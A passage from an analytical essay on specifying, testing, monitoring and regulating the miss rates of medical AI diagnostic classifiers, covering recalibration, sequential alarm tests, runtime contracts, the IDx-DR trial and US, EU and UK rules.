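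For images, the weights are the main difficulty. In the retinal study, a program could identify almost perfectly which database an image came from. The old and new images had so little in common that the estimated weights became practically unlimited, and no useful threshold remained.

Rescaling the scores did not help either. If a formula preserves the order of the scores and turns every 0.3 into 0.2, conformal risk control moves a threshold of 0.3 to 0.2, and the software marks the same pixels. The correction in the lung cancer study also preserved the order, but it changed who was released, because that study applied a single threshold to the scores for both outcomes.

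Unlabelled images cannot fully replace labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that without labels, no rule can recover the right threshold for every class under every possible shift. For example, the images for the pathologists in the last row of the first table are identical before and after their change of practice, but the miss rate is 5% in one case and 12.5% in the other.

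### Recalibrating on local cases

Labelled cases from the hospital itself avoid these assumptions. They reflect its scanners, patients and pathologists together, whatever caused the change. Using them still assumes that next year's patients will resemble those in the local sample.

Conditions can differ so much between hospitals that a shared calibration set can't replace a local one. *When Calibration Fails the Vulnerable Hospital* (Shahid, 2026) used brain tumour scans from 1,251 patients at 20 institutions. A single threshold calibrated on the pooled data met the limit for the average hospital, but 40% of the institutions exceeded it, the worst by 7.8 percentage points.

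The number of local cases needed depends on the guarantee. The retinal study needed only six labelled images for a 15% limit. Six is the smallest number that the formula for conformal risk control allows for that limit, and the threshold may then miss no more than about 0.8% of the vessel pixels in those six images on average. The guarantee also holds only on average.

For the CT scans, 25 local cases restored the high-confidence guarantee for six organs, with at least half of the marked tissue belonging to the right organ. A 10% limit at 90% confidence requires at least 22 cases, whatever the model. A guarantee that holds only on average took 10–15 cases, but even with 25 cases, more than 10% of an organ was missed in up to 17.4% of patients, compared with at most 1.0% under the high-confidence guarantee. Covering all 12 organs with one guarantee would take roughly twice as many cases, and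 some organs would still have no useful threshold.

Cancer screening needs many more scans than this. Nearly every abdominal CT scan shows a liver, so 25 scans provide 25 livers, but at a prevalence of 1% a hospital must screen about 2,500 people to find 25 cancers. Showing that a 5% limit is met takes at least 59 cancers. A hospital that sees 100 a year would need about seven months to collect them, plus time for follow-up, and a clinician would have to read the negative cases in the meantime.

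### Refusing unfamiliar images

Software can also reject images unlike those it was calibrated on. The retinal study describes a check that reliably detected unfamiliar sites without needing labels. It also describes a program whose error rate is guaranteed only on the images it accepts. Paragon Health Institute's *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* proposes a similar check for each patient. If the image is an outlier, the doctor could avoid using the device, seek a second opinion on its output or give the output less weight.

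The check works best for changes visible across the whole image, such as a new camera. A mammogram with a small early tumour can look otherwise ordinary, and the check would accept it because it resembles thousands of others. The check also cannot detect a change in pathologists' criteria, because that does not alter the images.

The classifier's confidence is not a dependable substitute. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* reports a wrong prediction on a chest X-ray for which one measure of confidence was low and another was high. A hospital that relied on the second measure would have accepted the error instead of sending the patient to a doctor.

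### Noticing that the miss rate has doubled

A hospital can count misses as outcomes arrive, but it has to account for checking repeatedly. If it tests each month's cases separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. Podkopaev and Ramdas give tests that remain valid however often the hospital checks. Their general method raises an alarm when a lower bound on the current error rate exceeds an upper bound on the old rate plus an agreed tolerance.

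A simple test of this kind keeps a running score. Suppose the permitted miss rate is 5% and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 10%. The score starts at 1. For each new cancer, the test multiplies the score by 2 if the classifier missed the cancer (10% divided by 5%) and by 0.947 if the classifier found it (90% divided by 95%). The test raises an alarm if the score ever reaches 20.

If the true miss rate is 5%, the average multiplier is

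$$0.05 \times 2 + 0.95 \times 0.947 = 1$$

so the bet is fair. A gambler who starts with £1 and plays a fair game without borrowing has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The hospital can therefore check its score after every cancer, for as many years as it likes, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

If the miss rate has risen to 10%, the alarm goes off after about 160 cancers on average. For a hospital with 100 cancers a year, that is 19 months. By then the classifier will have missed about 16 cancers, eight more than at the old rate. The timing varies a lot by chance. The alarm goes off within the first year about 42% of the time, and about a quarter of the time it takes more than two years.

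Larger changes show up sooner. Detecting a rise to 20% would take only about 35 cancers, or four months. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives the same general pattern, in which the expected delay shrinks as the increase in risk grows.

These figures are for a test that starts when the miss rate rises. A test that has already run for several good years will have a score far below 1, so it will take longer to reach the alarm level. One solution is to start a new test with every cancer and stop at the first alarm from any of them, but this creates more chances of a false alarm. Raising the alarm level from 20 to 1,000 guarantees that false alarms are at least 1,000 cancers, or ten years, apart on average. The average delay could then be as long as three and a half years.

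### Late and missing outcomes

Within weeks, a hospital learns from biopsies which cancers its classifier found, but it learns about the missed ones only when patients return. If it waits 12 months before counting a cleared patient as healthy, the average delay rises from 19 months to 31. Counting sooner would make the classifier look better than it is, because the found cancers would enter the test before the missed ones. In the lung cancer study, the outcome takes two years to establish, so recalibration can only use labels from patients seen at least two years earlier.

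Missing outcomes can prevent an alarm. Suppose the true miss rate is 10%, but half of the patients with missed cancers are treated elsewhere and the hospital never hears of them. Out of 100 cancers, the hospital knows of 90 that the classifier found and five that the classifier missed, so the miss rate appears to be 5.3%. At that rate the score in the betting test tends to fall, so the alarm may never sound. If the hospital knew that it was not hearing about half of the misses, it could test for a rise from 2.6% to 5.3% instead. Detecting that rise would take about three years, not counting follow-up, and would rely on that share staying constant.

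*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for labels by using a second model to predict the missing outcomes. The method then uses a few true labels to estimate the error in those predictions and subtract it. The limit on false alarms holds however bad the second model is, but a bad one does little to speed up detection. Methods with no true labels have to assume that the model's probabilities are accurate, which Zhang and colleagues say is difficult to validate. In a clinic, the few true labels should come from a random sample that includes cleared patients.

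Staff can detect some changes long before patients' outcomes are known. In the first table, the new scanner reduces the share of people flagged from 31% to 20%. With about 27 patients a day, staff could notice that within two weeks. The change in tumour severity, however, would reduce the number of people flagged by only about two a year.

Dolin and colleagues propose testing for a change in the data first, and testing the model's performance if they find one. Podkopaev and Ramdas warn that alarms about harmless changes waste money and time. In their experiment with handwritten digits, only moving the digits sideways consistently harmed the network, although this seems the mildest alteration to a person. A hospital can follow both papers by treating a shift in the inputs as a reason to label a sample of recent cases quickly, and judging the miss rate from the outcomes. The severity example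 also means that the hospital cannot wait for an input alarm before counting misses. Few manufacturers seem to plan for this. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### Runtime contracts

Many failures are simpler than a change in the miss rate, and software can detect them as they happen. A runtime contract is a set of conditions that a program checks while the classifier is in use. Software engineers have long used such contracts for ordinary code. In *MLGuard*, Wong, Barnett and colleagues (2023) propose wrapping a machine learning model in generated code that enforces the contract and responds to violations.

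Ahmed (2025), in *Designing Safety Specifications for Clinical AI*, wrote contracts for models that predict how long a patient will stay in hospital. They contain three kinds of condition:

- Preconditions apply to the input. The data must be intact, and must come from before the moment of prediction. The contract also covers patients whose stay has no recorded end.
- Postconditions apply to the output. The prediction must be a possible value, and the number of alerts must stay within a set budget.
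- Invariants must stay true over time. The ranges that the model predicts must contain the actual length of stay often enough, its probabilities must be calibrated, and its performance must not differ too much between groups of patients.

Ahmed ran the checks on one dataset from a single hospital and another from several hospitals. In the multi-hospital dataset, the predictions' average error was acceptable, but the predicted ranges contained the true length of stay far less often than they should have. Other models had well-calibrated probabilities but produced too many alerts. Simple fixes, such as widening the ranges or changing the alert threshold, often restored compliance without making the predictions less accurate.

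The skin cancer specification could have a similar contract. Before the classifier runs, a program could check that the photograph comes from a listed camera and that staff have recorded a lesion size of 15 mm or less. Afterwards, it could check that every lesion has a label and that the software discharges nobody with a suspicious lesion. It could also track the deferral rate against the 10% limit. Such checks enforce the assumptions about the environment that every guarantee depends on, and would catch careless mistakes, such as a photograph of an excluded lesion, within seconds.

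They cannot detect a missed melanoma. When the classifier labels a melanoma benign, the photograph is valid, the label is permitted and the discharge follows the rules. A program could recognise the error only if it had the correct diagnosis, in which case the classifier would be unnecessary. The contract's estimate of the miss rate can be updated once outcomes arrive, but while a hospital stay usually ends within days or weeks, a missed melanoma may take a year to surface. Even then, one miss would not violate a 3% limit.

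## What regulators ask for

No regulator in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires a formal specification for a diagnostic classifier, and very few of their rules set a maximum miss rate. One exception is the FDA's 2026 rule on optical devices for skin lesions, which requires at least 90% sensitivity for lesions likely to spread. In most other cases, the manufacturer proposes a figure, and a regulator or certification body decides whether it is good enough.

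### Clearance by comparison

Most AI devices enter the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This route does not require independent evidence of safety and effectiveness, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026).

Comparing a new device with an older one sets no absolute limit on its error rate. If the older device misses 10% of cancers, a new one with a similar miss rate may qualify, even if a hospital can accept a miss rate of only 5%. Small losses could also add up. If each new device can be two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80% in five steps, with every device passing its comparison.

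The FDA limits the risks of class II devices, the middle of three risk classes, with special controls, which are requirements specific to one type of device. The controls in eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* cover software that helps a clinician judge a lesion on a scan. The manufacturer must show that clinicians perform better with the software than without it. The test set must include enough cases from important groups to give a confidence interval for each group. The manufacturer must also submit a hazard analysis, a software requirements specification and pass/fail criteria.

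Those are most of the parts of a specification for misses, but the rule contains no numbers. It lets the manufacturer choose among "appropriate" measures of accuracy, including the ROC curve. A company could propose a minimum AUC as its main criterion, which would not limit misses.

The rule also assumes that a clinician makes every diagnosis, so it does not fit software that clears patients on its own. Triage software has a separate rule. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a chapter for regulatory staff, advises manufacturers to state that such devices only flag and prioritise patients and do not diagnose. If hospitals respect this restriction, the harm from a missed case stays closer to that of a delay.

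### Draft guidance and pre-approved changes

FDA's January 2025 guidance on the whole lifecycle of AI devices is still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has made finalising it a priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The final version will still be a set of recommendations, because FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers.

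A predetermined change control plan has more force. It lists the changes a manufacturer may make after clearance and the tests each new version must pass, and FDA reviews it in advance. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington, dates the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. The list of radiology devices reproduced by CustomsMobile now includes one type whose name mentions such a plan.

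A miss limit fits naturally in such a plan, which could allow a retrained skin classifier onto the market only if the upper confidence bound on its melanoma miss rate is at most 5%. Applying the 5% limit to the estimated miss rate instead would be much weaker. With 60 test melanomas, the plan would then accept up to three misses, and a new version with a true miss rate of 8% would pass about 28% of the time.

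### What the IDx-DR trial tested

IDx-DR was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to blood vessels that can cause blindness. Staff in a primary care office receive a recommendation on whether to refer the patient, and no clinician needs to look at the images.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study behind the authorisation. IDx, the manufacturer, funded it, and the FDA advised on the endpoints and statistics. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites, of whom 819 could be fully analysed. Of those 819, 198 had more than mild disease, and IDx-DR detected 173 of them.

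| | Value to rule out | Published endpoint | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | Above 85% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity | 77.5% | Above 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

The abstract reports that the system exceeded its endpoint of 85% sensitivity, but the confidence interval extends down to 81.8%. The trial had to reject the null hypothesis that sensitivity was below 75%. The team used 85% as the alternative hypothesis to plan the size of the study. The trial therefore showed with 97.5% confidence that sensitivity was above 75%, and its estimate happened to be above 85%. For specificity, even the lower end of the interval is above the published endpoint.

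IDx-DR could have missed 37 of the 198 people, a sensitivity of 81.3%, and an exact binomial test would still have ruled out a sensitivity of 75%. Showing that sensitivity was above 85% would have required no more than 19 misses, and IDx-DR missed 25.

Testing whether sensitivity exceeds 85% would have required a far larger trial. If the true sensitivity is 87.2%, a trial needs about 2,300 people with the disease to have an 85% chance of showing that it exceeds 85%, and this trial planned for 149.

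A minimum of 75% is easier to accept for this disease than it would be for melanoma. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists detected only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale. They also note that fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. Patients whose results show no disease or only mild disease should return every year, so many missed cases could be detected at a later visit.

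The trial did not set a separate limit for the most dangerous cases. IDx-DR detected 37 of 38 people whose photographs showed vision-threatening disease. When the researchers also counted swelling visible only on a scan of the retina's layers, it detected 47 of 51. With so few cases, the confidence interval for the second figure is wide, from 81.1% to 97.8%.

Several design choices made the result more trustworthy. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial and kept the company from accessing it. An independent reading centre provided the reference standard. Its experts did not know the software's results, and they used wider photographs than the software received, which made the test harder. An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory study where the experts graded the same images that the software analysed.

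More than half of the 198 people were recruited in a phase targeting those with poorly controlled blood sugar. The team corrected specificity for this but not sensitivity, so the sensitivity estimate may be too high if people recruited in that phase had more advanced disease that was easier to see.

The main figure also leaves out 33 people for whom the software returned no result, 10 of whom had the disease. Counting those 10 as misses would lower sensitivity to 83.2%, though a clinic that refers everyone without a result would not miss them. Another 40 people had no completed reference grading. If the software had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, with an interval starting at 76.7%. That interval would still have been entirely above 75%, but the estimate would have fallen below 85%.

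FDA had no earlier device to compare with IDx-DR, so it used the De Novo route, which creates a new device type. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* places retinal diagnostic software in class II. The special controls for this software require clinical performance testing but do not include the numbers from IDx-DR's trial. Later manufacturers can still use IDx-DR as their comparison, so the trial's results have a lasting influence.

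Basu and colleagues also used the IDx-DR endpoints as the basis for their benchmark for software that reads patients' messages without a doctor, requiring both sensitivity and specificity to be at least 80%. No tool met the benchmark, and the best balanced single tool reached only about 59% on each. The benchmark is still too lenient for some messages, such as those describing a heart attack, which can't wait until next year's examination as mild retinopathy usually can.

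### The 2026 discussion paper

In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces open-ended output such as text. Ordinary classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, are outside its scope, but the distinction is becoming less clear in radiology. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two products that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. FDA has given both a designation that speeds development and review, but the designation is not a clearance. A draft report that omits a tumour puts the patient in the same danger as a classifier that labels the image normal.

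The paper places each function on a grid with two axes. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists the steps on the first, which concerns what the software does:

- It gives information without directing anyone to act.
- It directs someone towards an action.
- It acts under a clinician's supervision.
- It acts fully autonomously.

The second axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, advice on treating a poison ivy rash ranks low and advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain ranks high, although both are only information.

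The axes resemble two factors in the miss budget. Autonomy affects the share of misses that someone catches in time, and consequence affects the share of the remaining misses that cause harm. The grid does not include the miss rate or prevalence, so it can show which devices need strict limits but not what those limits should be.

FDA would then assess a device somewhat as medicine assesses doctors. The manufacturer would first benchmark the device with large non-clinical tests of knowledge, safety and reliability, then confirm its performance with clinical evidence, which could range from old patient records to a randomised trial. Innolitics reports that the safety tests would cover both under-escalation, such as failing to send someone to hospital, and over-escalation. A program that sent everyone to an emergency department would fail, just as a classifier that flags everyone fails a minimum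 specificity requirement.

The paper calls for acceptance criteria fixed in advance but gives no values. Covington points out that it does not set the level of evidence for each region of the grid. Lenz makes the more basic criticism that the paper never explains how a manufacturer should derive the criteria from its design requirements. She suggests that this question should come before any discussion of risk or testing. A miss budget is an attempt to answer it.

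FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, partly because early studies can bankrupt a company. Lenz notes that FDA has suggested such trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them.

Relying on monitoring could leave patients with rare diseases poorly protected. One proposed form of monitoring is for clinicians to review a sample of the software's outputs. If 1% of patients have cancer and the software misses 5% of them, only one case in 2,000 is a missed cancer, and a clinician who reviews 1,000 random cases has about a 61% chance of seeing none. Monitoring is better suited to detecting common errors than to showing that the software's miss rate stays within a limit.

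FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority for these approaches. Another law firm commentary, Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*, argues that the approaches would almost certainly require changes to statute.

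### Two sets of rules in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires diagnostic devices to be accurate enough for their intended purpose and manufacturers to state the limits of that accuracy. The manufacturer's clinical evaluation plan must also specify the parameters for judging whether the benefits justify the risks. These duties come close to requiring a written limit on missed cases, but the regulation lets the manufacturer choose both the measure and the value.

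The higher a device's class, the more closely outsiders examine that choice. Software that informs diagnosis is normally in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. From class IIa upwards, an independent certification organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer's evidence, but no class has a maximum miss rate. DERM is in class III, while *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* gives IDx-DR's class as IIa.

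The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. Article 15 requires providers to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires a risk management system and testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the intended purpose.

That phrase is the nearest European law comes to requiring a checkable specification. It prevents a manufacturer from choosing its limit after testing. The manufacturer could still choose a poor metric, such as a minimum NPV that would be met by a program that labels every patient disease-free. A notified body ought to reject that metric as unsuitable, but the Act does not name a better one.

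As adopted, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest for products such as medical devices. In December it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk duties would not apply to them directly. Neither proposal included a numerical limit on misses.

### Britain and the international standards

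Great Britain's device law dates from 2002 and follows older EU directives. It uses the same four class names as the newer EU rules, but some software that those rules put in class IIa or above can be in class I in Britain, which lets the manufacturer certify its own product. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), plans to move much of this software into higher classes. Britain also accepts CE-marked devices, so European certification often determines what evidence a British hospital receives.

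The MHRA has so far focused its AI work on methods. In 2024 it opened the AI Airlock, in which manufacturers and regulators examine difficult products together, and in 2025 it launched a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. The NHS standard DCB0129 requires makers of health software used in England to produce a clinical safety case. None of these sets a limit on missed findings, and NICE's conditions on DERM concern its use in the NHS rather than permission to sell it.

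International standards are closer in spirit to formal specification. IEC 62304, the main standard for medical device software, requires manufacturers to write software requirements that are unambiguous and testable. "The classifier should reliably find melanoma" would fail that requirement, while "the miss rate for melanoma is at most 3%" is much closer to meeting it. Manufacturers can write requirements in ordinary language and do not have to provide mathematical proof.

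Guidance for machine learning is more general. BS/AAMI 34971, published in 2023, explains how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning, including hazards from biased data and from people trusting the software too much. In January 2025 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, issued ten principles of good machine learning practice. The principles include using representative data, testing under clinically relevant conditions and monitoring after release, but they don't set a maximum miss rate.

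### From specification to rule

The table shows the documents in which regulators ask for each part of a miss specification. The US column covers software for lesions suspicious of cancer unless another device is named.

| Part | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Labelling must describe the patients and compatible imaging equipment | Device regulation: the manufacturer states the intended purpose and patient group | The manufacturer states the intended purpose |
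| Critical category | Enough cases from important groups. The skin lesion rule singles out lesions likely to spread | None named. Risk management should identify them | None named |
| Miss limit | Manufacturer's pass/fail criteria. The skin lesion rule sets 10%, or more if justified | AI Act: thresholds defined in advance, with values left to the manufacturer | None |
| Confidence | Intervals for important groups, with no required bound | None | None |
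| Monitoring | Nothing in the special controls. General rules require reports of deaths and serious injuries | Device regulation: a surveillance plan and reports of rising incident rates | A surveillance plan and similar reports, since June 2025 |

The row on confidence has the largest gap. None of these rules for AI classifiers requires a confidence bound to lie within the miss limit, so a manufacturer can often rely on an estimate from a small test.

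The European monitoring duty requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in certain incidents above the frequency they forecast. This is useful because it makes them write down a forecast. But an incident, such as a missed cancer, is counted only if somebody traces it back to the software.

### Three devices out of 1,357

A device can satisfy every applicable rule without any evidence that it improves patients' health. A 2026 study in *PLOS Digital Health*, reported by TechTarget, examined all 1,357 AI devices cleared in the United States up to December 2025. The researchers could link only 34 to registered prospective trials, and only three to an evaluation of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Companies led 32 of the 34 trials, most of which focused on accuracy.

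The true numbers may be somewhat higher, because the researchers searched PubMed and followed trial links in FDA's public summaries and could have missed trials that appeared in neither. Some products, such as software that measures organ volume, don't need an outcome trial. But even ten times as many outcome evaluations would cover only about 2% of the devices.

Radiology accounts for 78% of the cleared devices, and only 1% of those had links to prospective trials. The researchers propose that the FDA require companies to register prospective trials before clearance for all class II and III AI devices. That would be excessive for low-risk measurement tools but much more reasonable for software that sends patients home, because a limit on misses cannot show whether those patients live as long as they would have with a human reader.

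### Fixed limits in law

US law already sets a numerical limit for another kind of diagnostic test. FDA's *Microbiology Devices; Reclassification of Influenza Virus Antigen Detection Test Systems* (2017) moved rapid flu tests from class I to class II and added special controls. The text reproduced by LegalFix requires tests compared with an accepted molecular method to detect at least 80% of positive samples, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval at 70% or higher. By the Wilson formula, a test that detects exactly 80% therefore needs at least 85 positive samples to pass. The rule also requires manufacturers to retest their tests every year against current strains.

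This rule covers the limit, the confidence level and part of the monitoring in a few lines. Every company faces the same standard and cannot choose an easier one after seeing its results. A hospital can compare products without investigating how each manufacturer set its pass mark. A similar rule for autonomous classifiers would also protect patients from a chain of comparisons in which each product is slightly worse than the last.

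Flu tests are unusually easy to regulate with a limit on missed cases. Infected patients are plentiful in winter, and a laboratory can confirm or rule out infection within a day or so, whereas a limit on missed breast cancers would also have to define a follow-up period.

The IDx-DR results show how much such definitions matter. Nearly identical versions of the software had a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory and 87% in the trial. Under a legal minimum of 90%, the software would have passed on the laboratory result and failed on the trial result, although the trial was the better test. If the law set only the number, manufacturers would have a reason to choose weaker reference standards and easier patients.

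A strict numerical threshold can also block a device that would help patients. If FDA had required 95% sensitivity for retinal screening, it would have rejected IDx-DR, and many patients would have had no examination. In its response to the discussion paper, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses including device manufacturers, warns against abrupt category lines. It argues that small differences in how a company describes a device could lead to very different obligations, so companies would design around the boundary instead of the risk. Its members would benefit from flexible rules, but the concern is fair, because a classifier that misses 4.9% of cancers is hardly safer than one that misses 5.1%.

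These objections are persuasive against a single limit for all medical AI, but much less so against limits for particular uses. A rule for software that discharges patients with suspected skin cancer could define the patients, the reference standard and the follow-up period, then set a confidence bound for melanoma. FDA's skin lesion rule does some of this, but it would be stronger if its 90% figure clearly applied to the confidence bound.

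For uses with too little evidence to set a legal miss limit, the law could still require manufacturers to publish their own limit for each critical category and the definitions behind it. Hospitals could then see, for example, that one product's "95% sensitivity" was an estimate from 60 archived cancers and another's was a lower bound from 2,000 consecutive cancers.
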